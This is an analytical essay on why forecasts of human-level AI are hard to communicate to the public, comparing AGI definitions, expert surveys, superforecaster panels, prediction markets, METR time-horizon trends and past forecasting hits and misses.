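# Why forecasts of human-level AI are hard to communicate to the public

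## What is being forecast, and the complaint that the public is not listening

In February 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told the Indian investor and podcast host Nikhil Kamath that AI models were close to the level of human intelligence and that society at large did not seem to recognize it. "It's as if this tsunami is coming at us," he said. He said it was close enough to see on the horizon, but people still dismissed it as "just a trick of the light" (transcript in The Singju Post, 2026).

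Amodei trained as a biophysicist, moved into AI at Baidu and Google, and led research at OpenAI before he and several colleagues left to found Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. So he is helping to build the technology he warns about. Angelo (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort*, noted that Anthropic launched new products for human resources and investment banking the day the remark became news. Amodei maintains that warning about risks is against his company's commercial interest. Kamath told him directly that such talk creates more distrust than trust.

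Amodei made the remark while answering Kamath's question about whether he had grown more pessimistic over the previous two years. He said that on balance he had not, because the technical work on controlling AI systems had gone a little better than he expected, though public awareness had gone a little worse. He added that governments had not acted on the risks because the public had not taken them in. He thinks people are missing both that very capable AI is near and that it is dangerous. Someone could easily accept one of these claims without the other, and many enthusiasts believe that such AI is near but not that it is dangerous.

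Other leaders in the field give similarly short dates. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, reported that Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, had narrowed his forecast to two to three years. The forecasters are not all claiming the same thing, so it helps to know what they are claiming before asking whether the public believes them.

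### Where the line is

Human-level AI, usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely means AI that can do mental work about as well as people across nearly all fields. Benjamin Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* traces the term AGI to about 2007, when the researcher Ben Goertzel wanted a contrast with "narrow" AI, such as a program that can only play chess. The loose definition leaves open which people the AI must match, in how many fields, and at what price.

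Shane Legg, another DeepMind co-founder, defines "minimal AGI" as an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform, which is a fairly low bar. In an interview covered in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, he gave it a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2028.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, sets a much higher one. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) repeatedly surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey that defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every primarily non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least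 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. The system also had to cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labor. The experts' median answer was 2050.

A system that can do office work, hold a conversation and learn a new card game about as well as the average adult might well pass Legg's test, but it would fail the institute's. So would a far stronger system that beat nearly every lawyer, accountant and engineer but could not match good structural geologists. A model that could do all of this work would still fail if its laboratory had not released it, or if it cost ten times a human salary to run.

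Those two dates are twenty-two years apart, and Legg and the panel probably disagree about how fast AI is moving. But part of the gap seems to come from their definitions. Legg also has a higher standard, full AGI, which covers the whole range of human cognition, including developing new scientific theories and composing symphonies. He expects it three to six years after minimal AGI, so his date can shift by as much as six years with no change in his view of progress. The rest of the gap looks like real disagreement, although full AGI and the institute's standard don't match closely enough to be sure how much.

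Hassabis means human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. He has proposed an "Einstein Test," which a system would pass by coming up with general relativity after being trained only on what was known in 1911. Almost no human could pass it. Amodei's favored image, a "country of geniuses in a datacenter," is more demanding still. It means machines with Nobel-level ability across many fields that can work on their own, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* summarized his January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, as forecasting them within a year or two. When he compared AI to a tsunami on Kamath's podcast a month later, he spoke only of models reaching the level of human intelligence. Elsewhere in the same conversation he brought up the country of geniuses again and called it possible, "maybe even likely," that AI will in the long run be better than people at basically everything,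 so a listener might not know which of these he meant by the tsunami.

Some researchers have tried to replace the argument with a measurement. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets the bar at the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult" and adapts the test batteries that psychologists use on people. It scores ten areas, such as reasoning, memory and perception, and 100% counts as AGI. GPT-4, a model from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. Both models are now old, but the unevenness of their scores still matters. *A Definition of AGI* reports that they did well in areas that depend on knowledge and very poorly at storing long-term memories. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares families of AGI definitions, points out that this kind of definition requires parity in every area, so a system with one severe weakness does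 not qualify, however strong it is elsewhere.

By September 2026 the confusion had reached the point where prominent people were announcing that AGI already existed. OpenAI had just released its GPT-6 Astra model. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that "AGI has arrived," and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there." AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists. It was Huang's second such declaration that year, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. Brockman did not commit to a particular model in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. He guessed that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross "most people's AGI threshold."

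Within a single year, a member of the public could have heard that AGI was here, that it was two years away, and that it was due around 2050, each from someone well qualified to judge. Some of these statements are compatible because they define AGI differently, so it would be partly wrong to conclude that the experts had no idea. But a listener would have needed the definitions to see this, and headlines rarely include them.

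### A date stands for a spread of probabilities

Headlines also omit the uncertainty. In this field, a timeline is a spread of probabilities over years, and the single date that headlines quote is one point in that spread.

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance of AGI by 2028, a 50% chance by 2035 and a 90% chance by 2070. Her median forecast is 2035, the year by which she thinks AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. For a group, the median forecast is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order. Three journalists report her forecast. One writes "AGI could come by 2028," another writes "AGI expected in 2035," and the third writes that AGI may still not exist in 2070. All three have reported her correctly, but readers who see all three stories will think they have met three experts who contradict each other, or one who keeps changing her mind.

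Her spread is also lopsided. The 40 percentage points of probability below the median span seven years, while the 40 above it span thirty-five. This is common when the event might be close but might also be delayed by some unknown obstacle. With a spread this uneven, no single year conveys the forecast well.

Suppose that 2028 ends without AGI and she has learned nothing else. She had placed 10% on the early years, which are now ruled out. Half of the remaining 90% falls before the date when her original curve reached 55%, so that date becomes her new median. It is somewhat later than 2035, probably in the later 2030s. She was not wrong about 2028, since she had given odds of nine to one against, but readers of the first headline will remember a failed prediction.

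The LEAP forecasts show how much a median can leave out. In April and May 2026, the institute asked its panelists how likely it was that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, and in what year this would happen if it did. The median answer to the first question was 80%. Assuming it does happen, the median forecast gave a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying these by 80% gives about a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2039 and 40% by 2050, with even odds some years later. This calculation is rough because it combines median answers to separate questions. "Experts expect AGI by 2050" is a reasonable headline, but it leaves out the 20% chance of no AGI this century and the 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2039, which is most relevant to anyone deciding whether to prepare.

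Amodei's forecasts give a condition rather than a range. In the January essay he wrote that if the exponential progress continues, "which is not certain," AI will overtake people at practically every task within a few years at most. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026), published that June, he wrote that a country of geniuses is likely if the scaling laws hold for another year or two. Scaling laws are observed regularities in how AI models improve as developers give them more computing power and data. He did not give odds for the condition in either passage, so a listener cannot turn the forecast into a timeline. The podcast version left out the condition and described a wave that anyone could see, which is the point that doubters dispute.

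### Four complaints in one

"The public is not listening" could mean several things, and different evidence bears on each. It is worth pulling them apart:

1. People have not heard the forecast.
2. They have heard it and do not believe it.
3. They believe it but do not think it concerns them.
4. They believe it and see nothing to do about it.

Amodei's remark mixes some of these together. A lack of "wider recognition" suggests that people have not heard the forecasts, while the trick of the light describes people who have looked and talked themselves out of believing what they saw. The distinction matters because more publicity helps only those who have not heard, and it may only add to the worry of someone who feels powerless.

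Whether people have heard the forecasts is the easiest to check, because pollsters can ask them. Todd estimates that only about 10% of the public know what "AGI" stands for, and he says that even at the biggest AI conference just 70% seemed to know. These figures are a reason to be careful about using the abbreviation in public, but they don't show that people are unaware of the idea. Someone can know that some companies expect machines to outthink us soon without ever having seen the acronym.

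Disbelief is harder to measure. Researchers can ask people when they expect some milestone and compare their dates with the experts' dates, but somebody who has never heard a forecast will also give a later date. The public members of LEAP, for example, expect slower progress than the experts, which could reflect either disbelief or unfamiliarity with the forecasts. To tell the two apart, a researcher has to give people the forecast and see whether their answers change. Doubting a forecast also does not always mean rejecting expert opinion. A person who doubts that AI will surpass everyone within two years agrees with the median expert on the LEAP panel, at least under that panel's strict definition.

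Amodei's own explanation of the doubters is fairly sympathetic. In the June essay he wrote that he and others could see where the exponential trend was heading, while people who looked only at what AI could do at the time saw something mundane, comparable to a consumer app or cryptocurrency. By this account, the doubters judged the present correctly but did not extrapolate. Whether they should have depends on how far one can trust the trend.

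Researchers can test whether people think the forecast concerns them by asking the same person about jobs in general and then about their own job. A gap between the answers would support the complaint. But it is easy to find people whom the complaint does not describe. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in rural Minnesota, told the Associated Press that he could picture self-driving trucks on the interstate around the clock, and that his top worry about AI was the loss of jobs, including his own.

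The last possibility is that people believe the forecast but see nothing they can do about it. They may then go on with their day, which looks like indifference from the outside. Landymore, in *Anthropic CEO Warns of “Tsunami” on Horizon*, suspects that the warnings contribute to this, because dire predictions from AI executives reinforce the fatalistic idea that the technology's advance is inevitable. Amodei acknowledged in June that it would have been hard for governments to design the right policies even if they had wanted to act, because the radical effects had not yet appeared and their exact form was unknown. Individuals have more modest options. Kamath mentioned on the podcast that he had hired a developer to teach him to use AI coding tools for a couple of hours a day, largely because he feared missing out.

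All four groups surely exist, but nobody can tell from an executive's impression how large each one is or whether together they make up most of the public.

The premise that people are broadly dismissive is in dispute. In the autumn of 2026, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that 64% of Americans held that view. The headline finding of Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) was that 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. These respondents do not seem dismissive. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), Americans wanted development slowed but not stopped. By then Amodei was also saying "We need to slow down", in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), so he and much of the public had come to agree on that question.

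These polls came more than half a year after the podcast, in a period of very fast progress, so they cannot show that he was wrong in February. People can also worry about AI while thinking that human-level AI is decades away. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of AI progress and concluded that the general public and the superforecasters had expected too little, while company leaders had expected slightly too much. Most people could therefore have been alarmed about AI and still have underestimated it.

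## How experts arrive at dates for human-level AI

Nobody has a proven way to date an invention that does not exist yet, so forecasters of human-level AI use several methods. They poll researchers, recruit people with good forecasting records, run prediction markets, project the growth of computing power and extend trends in what AI can do. The heads of AI laboratories rely largely on what they see at work. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review of most of these methods for the research organization RAND, found that forecasts from surveys, markets and models of computing growth had all moved toward earlier dates over about five years. The dates still differ by decades, partly because forecasters ask different people different questions.

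### Polling AI researchers

One of the most quoted dates, 2047, comes from a survey of 2,778 AI researchers that Grace, Stewart and colleagues ran in the autumn of 2023 and published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They invited everyone they could reach who had published at six leading venues in the previous year, around 20,000 people. AI Impacts, the group behind the survey, says in its *FAQ* that the invitation gave the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and offered payment, so that the replies would not come mainly from people with strong views about AI risk. About 15% took part, a fairly normal rate for a mailing of that size.

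Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points, averaged the curves, and took the year in which the average reached 50%. That year can differ a lot from the middle respondent's answer. If one respondent gives a milestone a 90% chance by 2040 and another gives it 10%, the average curve reaches 50% in 2040, a year that neither of them would have chosen as the 50% date.

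Grace and colleagues asked survey respondents to forecast the same event, machines that outperform people at every task, in two ways. Half received fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and supplied the years, while the other half received fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and supplied the probabilities. The first group gave the event a 50% chance of happening within 17 years, and the second within 34 years. The researchers do not know which version is more accurate, so they gave the two equal weight, which produced a combined 50% date of 2047.

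Another change of wording moved the date much further. Some respondents forecast "high-level machine intelligence," which exists when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others forecast "full automation of labor," which exists when machines could be built to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both groups were told to ignore cases where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption." Since an occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, a machine that beats people at every task should be able to do every job. Yet the forecast reached 50% in 2047 for tasks but not until 2116 for occupations.

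Grace and colleagues say they don't know what accounts for the 69-year gap between the tasks and occupations forecasts. Their 2016 and 2022 surveys also found a gap of more than sixty years, so it isn't peculiar to one sample. They suggest several possible explanations. Only the tasks question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the occupations question, respondents had to estimate when AI could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job that would be among the last to go. Picturing AI in specific jobs such as surgery may have made full automation seem less plausible. Some respondents may also have thought of physical work only when they read "occupations," or imagined employers replacing their staff, despite the instruction not to. The two sets of questions differed in all these ways at once,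 so the survey results can't be used to separate these explanations.

Arithmetic also explains part of the gap's size, because a moderate difference in confidence can produce a large difference in dates. The forecasts reached a 10% probability only ten years apart, in 2027 for tasks and 2037 for occupations, but probability curves like these tend to flatten later on. Where a curve rises by half a percentage point a year, a group that is 15 points less confident reaches 50% thirty years later.

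In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger thezvi wrote that the contrast between the answers to the survey's two questions "makes no sense," and considered 2047 late but reasonable. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* pools the answers to both questions, whereas earlier summaries showed only the question about tasks. Pooling gives a date later than 2047, so the survey's best-known number depends on which questions the analyst includes.

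RAND's review shows how easily such details get lost. Language models wrote most of its text, and although human researchers checked every reference, they missed mistakes about the survey by Grace and colleagues. In one chapter, Sarma and colleagues define high-level machine intelligence as the ability to do most human professions as well as a typical person. That definition comes from an older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, and it makes 2047 look like a forecast of fairly ordinary competence. They also write that full automation of labor requires economic deployment, although the survey's wording excluded that requirement. They put the effect of framing within one definition at ten to fifteen years, but Grace and colleagues found a difference of seventeen.

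Forecasts also depend on who answers. In Grace's survey, respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than the rest. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that participants in the project's previous forecasting exercise gave a median date of 2030 for AI better than humans at every cognitive task. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes these participants, with some simplification, as junior AI professionals. Three-quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance that such AI would lead to extremely bad outcomes like human extinction. They answered later than Grace's respondents and their definition left out physical work, both of which could make their date earlier, but people who volunteer for an AI forecasting exercise probably expect faster progress than the average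 researcher anyway.

AI Impacts, which ran the survey, treats the dates as rough estimates. The respondents know how AI works, but that does not make them good at predicting when things will happen.

### Adding people with a forecasting record

The Forecasting Research Institute built LEAP partly to address this weakness. The institute asks specialists and superforecasters the same questions, surveys them about once a month, and favors questions it can score later. Panelists also explain their forecasts, and Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) analyzed 1.7 million words of this reasoning for the first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*.

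In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of April and May 2026, superforecasters and experts gave nearly the same forecasts for AGI under the institute's strict definition. Both groups put the chance of it arriving before 2100 at 80%. Assuming it does, the median date was 2047 for the superforecasters and 2050 for the experts.

This agreement is some evidence that the experts' late date is not just a quirk of their profession, but it is limited because superforecasters proved themselves on short-range questions and nobody has a track record on AGI. The question also has a built-in delay, because it is about when more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists, and a system could meet the standard for some time before then.

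Experts can give a late date for AGI and still expect enormous change before it arrives. The same panelists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. On average, the experts gave a 35% chance that AI would rank with electricity, 24% that it would rank with agriculture, and 11% that it would rank with the rise of humans. That adds up to a 70% chance that AI will be at least as important as electricity by 2040, ten years before their median date for AGI.

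LEAP's first report also shows how a forecast can change when it is reported. It described three scenarios for 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, and said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid one. The experts had instead estimated what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened.

A predicted share of votes is not a probability. Someone who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be almost certain that the candidate will win. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal shows that the chance of a panel judging progress to be rapid can also differ from the chance of rapid progress itself. A forecaster might see a 23% chance of rapid progress, a 90% chance that the panel would recognize it if it came, and a 20% chance that the panel would mistakenly pick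 "rapid" if it did not. She should then put the chance of a "rapid" verdict at 36%, because 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 is about 0.36. The survey's panelists had predicted shares of votes, but a footnote in the report described the question as being about the panel's verdict, and the main text described it as being about progress itself.

The panelists may have been confused too. The question was three and a half pages long, mostly scenario descriptions, and one superforecaster later said he had misread it. The corrected sentence, that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose "rapid," describes the question accurately, but it is unclear what the respondents meant by their answers.

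The institute corrected the report and, according to a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the launch post as well. It had asked the question indirectly because people in 2030 may disagree about whether progress has been rapid, but anyone can count the panel's votes and score the forecast. Ezra Karger of the institute objected that each of the report's five main findings rested on several pieces of evidence, and titotal agreed that this was fair, since the problem affected one question out of 18. However, that question was the closest to what most readers wanted to know.

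### Crowds, markets and computing power

Prediction platforms collect forecasts from anyone who wants to take part, instead of from a panel. Manifold runs markets, while Metaculus scores its users' forecasts and combines them. Sarma and colleagues report that the Metaculus median for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Forecasts on these platforms change within days of a new model's release, while a large survey takes months. Metaculus also has a good record on questions that have already closed.

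The platforms have to define exactly what will count as AGI, and the criteria they can check tend to be narrower and easier to meet than what most people mean by the term. Sarma and colleagues think this makes the forecast dates earlier. Prices in real-money markets can also understate the probability of distant events. Suppose a contract pays $1 in 2050 if AGI exists by then, and a safe investment earns 5% a year. A trader who is certain of the payout should still pay only about 31 cents for the contract in 2026, because 31 cents invested safely would also grow to about $1 by 2050. Someone who read that price as a probability would think the trader saw only a 31% chance of AGI by 2050.

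Another approach starts from computing power. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation the human brain performs and projected when AI developers would have comparable resources. Her "Biological Anchors" model gave a median date around 2050. Later analyses that used similar models with newer trends arrived at about 2030.

Estimates of how much computation the brain performs differ by orders of magnitude, and the effect on the forecast date depends on how fast computing power grows. Sarma and colleagues estimate that the computing used to train leading models grows fourfold to sixfold a year. At fourfold growth, a thousandfold error in the brain estimate moves the date by about five years. If growth slowed to a doubling every two years, the same error would move it by twenty. The forecasting model also assumes that a machine with as much computing power as a brain would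 think like one, which it might not.

Tom Davidson's 2023 model adds a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. Its results depend heavily on how quickly AI can take over research tasks. This is among the things forecasters most disagree about, but they have to state their estimate to use the model.

### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, supplies the trend that recent forecasts use most. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the measurement. METR estimates how long a human expert needs for each task in a set, mostly software tasks, and then has the AI attempt them. AI tends to do well on tasks that take people a few minutes and worse on longer ones, so METR fits a curve of success against human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, so a model with a five-hour horizon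 succeeds about half the time on tasks that would take a person five hours. The model itself may take only minutes, whether it succeeds or fails.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. It has grown faster more recently. In early 2026, METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6.

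To get a date from this trend, a forecaster has to choose a target horizon. If the target is a working year, about 2,000 hours, the horizon has to double 7.4 times from 12 hours. AI would reach the target in mid-2030 if the horizon doubles every seven months, or in the summer of 2028 if it doubles every four months. The assumed pace therefore changes the date by almost two years. It also remains an open question whether a year-long horizon would amount to human-level AI.

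The starting point is also uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for that 12-hour estimate. The interval is wide because the model could already do nearly everything in METR's task set. METR had also timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated how long the others take. In the example, the four-month date would move about five months later if the true value were at the bottom of the interval, and about ten months earlier if it were at the top.

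Uncertainty about how long tasks take humans affects the trend in METR's time horizons less than it affects any single model's score. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis while allowing for failed human attempts and guessed times. A systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. An error that changes every horizon by the same proportion does not change the growth rate. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people.

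A more serious doubt is whether success on these tasks carries over to ordinary work. Developers can train a model intensively on coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers. It is harder to train one to choose a good research direction, because it may take years to find out whether the choice was right. METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports fast progress but also growing difficulty in measuring it. The models did poorly on the tasks that called for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

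*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR's trend with data that OpenAI and Google released about their internal use of AI. At 80% success, horizons projected from METR's chart were 33 times as long as those OpenAI observed and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is only about five doublings, so if horizons in real work also doubled every four months, they would trail the chart by about 20 months, and a forecast for 2028 would become one for 2030. Naam also finds that the gap is widening, which is more damaging to the forecast because a growing lag could delay the date for much longer.

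Forecasters use the AI Futures Model to turn time horizons into dates. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The forecasters choose the time horizon they think such a system would need, estimate how fast horizons are growing, and simulate how progress speeds up as AI takes over more of the research. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) shows how the date changes with these choices. Daniel Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. After seeing what Claude Opus 4.6 could do, he also cut the horizon he thought necessary, at 80% success, from three years to one. Cutting the required horizon alone removes about 1.6 doublings, or half a year. His median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029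 to mid-2028.

The trend came from measurements, but the forecasters had to judge where to set the threshold, and there may be no finite horizon that is right. They later added a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers, for which they find the threshold easier to set. In the summer of 2026, Kokotajlo put the current speed at 2 times normal and the required speed at 20 times, and assumed that the extra speed above normal doubles every five months. The extra speed has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months.

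In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their dates again in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, responding to METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI's own help. They wrote that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, meaning that a company would choose automated researchers alone over a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given this only even odds of happening before 2029. The forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows progress by much, and the group warned that it had published in a hurry and might have made modeling errors.

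### The view from inside the laboratories

Company leaders give earlier dates than almost any in the surveys. Amodei, Hassabis and Legg all give dates before 2030, though for very different kinds of AI. Murphy and colleagues found that the vast majority of LEAP forecasts predicted far less progress than the leaders' warnings of imminent superintelligence imply.

Amodei's reasoning, as Sarma and colleagues summarize it, is that AI systems good at coding and research help to produce the next generation, which is better at both. Davidson put the same loop into equations with estimated inputs. Amodei relies instead on observations of his own company and doesn't publish a calculation that outsiders could rerun.

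What AI company insiders see may be valuable evidence. The METR estimate that moved the AI Futures group drew on Anthropic's internal evidence, and the published version was heavily redacted. If a partial look inside one company could shift experienced forecasters that far, people with full access may have good reason for their short timelines. Outsiders can't tell whether they do, and the companies' spending doesn't settle the question. Sarma and colleagues point out that the firms investing the most are often the ones with the boldest timelines, so their spending reflects their forecasts and does not independently confirm them. A company might also spend heavily just because it fears that a rival will get there first.

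### What is left when the definitions are lined up

| Forecaster | What has to exist | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, autumn 2023 | Machines better and cheaper than people at every task | Even odds by 2047 |
| AI researchers, autumn 2023 | Machines better and cheaper than people in every occupation | Even odds by 2116 |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | A product that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every non-physical occupation, at up to five times the human cost | Median 2050, if before 2100 |
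| LEAP superforecasters, spring 2026 | The same | Median 2047, if before 2100 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI researchers that a company would choose over the best human team | Probably 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Amodei, January 2026 | Nobel-level ability in many fields, working on its own | One to two years, if the trend continues |
| Hassabis, October 2026 | The full range of human cognitive abilities | Two to three years |
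| Legg | The cognitive tasks that most people can do | At least even odds by 2028 |

Legg's date is early partly because of the definition he uses, though he expects even full AGI well before the panel's median. The AI Futures date concerns only AI research, and a system could excel at that while failing at many other professions.

Differences in definition cannot explain why Amodei's date is so early. If they explained the whole spread, more demanding standards would have later dates, and his standard is among the most demanding in the table. Machines with Nobel-level ability in many fields would presumably pass most of LEAP's test, though they might fail in a few occupations. LEAP also requires that the system be on sale, affordable and acknowledged by most of the panel, which could add some years but is unlikely to add twenty. Even the early end of the experts' forecast, a 25% chance by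 2039, is a decade after Amodei's date. Definitions largely fail to explain Hassabis's date too, especially if he holds AI to his Einstein Test. Amodei's forecast is conditional on the trend continuing, so he and the panel may disagree partly about how likely that is.

Experts seem to disagree mainly about how far the present trend will continue. Amodei and the AI Futures forecasters expect AI that is good at coding to speed up AI research, and the improvement to spread to other abilities. Some doubters, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, think language models lack something essential, such as an internal model of the world, that more computing power won't provide. LeCun said in 2024 that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade," and possibly much longer. Others accept that AI is improving quickly at tasks where a computer can check the results, but doubt that it will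 improve as quickly at other tasks.

Experts also disagree when the question leaves little room for interpretation. In 2025 LEAP asked experts how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. The median answer was 60%. Sarma and colleagues report that a quarter of the experts answered about 81% or higher and another quarter about 30% or lower. Across all the questions in that first report, Murphy and colleagues attribute about half of the variation to differences between experts and the rest to each expert's own uncertainty. A reporter who interviewed only one expert and recorded the full answer would therefore still get a wide range of years.

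## How earlier forecasts of AI progress turned out

Several forecasts of human-level AI have passed their deadlines without coming true. Forecasts of narrower achievements, such as a medal at a mathematics contest, are easier to judge, and in recent years most of them have instead underestimated progress.

### Deadlines that passed

Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, wrote in 1965 that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do." That is close to the definition of full automation of labor in Grace's survey, and no such machines existed in 1985. Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at MIT, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be largely solved within a generation, and this prediction also failed. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as expecting "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human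 being" in three to eight years, though Minsky later said the magazine had misquoted him.

The programs of that period could prove theorems in logic and solve algebra problems, which most people find hard. Tasks any child can do, such as recognizing a dog or following a story, turned out to be harder to program, although many researchers had assumed they would need only a little more work.

A predicted event can still happen after its deadline has passed. In 1958 Simon and his colleague Allen Newell predicted that a computer would become world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the reigning champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, about three decades late.

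Company leaders have missed more recent deadlines. In April 2024 Elon Musk, the founder of the AI company xAI, said that if AGI means "smarter than the smartest human," it would probably arrive "next year, within two years." When the two years ended in April 2026, the best 80% time horizon on METR's chart was an hour and a half, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. This means the model succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that take a person that long, which is hard to reconcile with AI smarter than the smartest human.

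Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025 that in "three to six months" AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code," and in twelve months it might be writing "essentially all of the code." In October 2025 he said the 90% prediction had come true inside Anthropic and at some companies it worked with. But he had not limited the original prediction to those companies, and the share across the software industry was far lower.

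The prediction also mattered less than it sounded. *The Wire* (2026), AI Forecast Ledger's log of news that bears on dated predictions, links it to a study reported by Ars Technica in October 2026. The study found that coding agents produced more code but not more finished software, because human reviewers could not keep up.

Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in January 2025 that "we may see" the first AI agents "join the workforce" that year and "materially change the output of companies." (An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself.) The result was mixed. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, noted that general-purpose agents such as OpenAI's own ChatGPT agent struggled to attract many users. But agents did join one profession, programming. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, was bringing in revenue at a rate of more than $500 million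 a year by September 2025, and its use had grown more than tenfold in three months. Altman's prediction can't be scored strictly because he said only that these things "may" happen, which would not have been wrong even if none of them had.

### Events that came sooner than expected

The best-documented misses in the other direction come from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts in AI, nuclear weapons, biology and other sources of catastrophic risk. They worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and tried to persuade each other, and the institute rewarded both accuracy and persuasive argument. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports known outcomes for 38 of the 172 questions.

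One question was whether AI would achieve gold-medal performance by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. The superforecasters put the chance at 2.3%, and the experts put it at 8.6%. It happened in July 2025, when models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems.

The Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters scored about 0.95 and the experts about 0.84, so both groups would have done much better by answering 50%.

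That is only one question, and two or three of every hundred events that a good forecaster rates at 2.3% should happen. But forecasters had made similar mistakes before. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* quotes Eli Lifland, one of the project's forecasters, who wrote in July 2022, while the tournament was under way, that he and the crowd had "badly underestimated" progress on MATH, a set of competition problems, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects. He moved his median for AGI from 2060 to 2050. So at least some forecasters knew by then that they had underestimated AI progress, and the tournament's participants underestimated it again.

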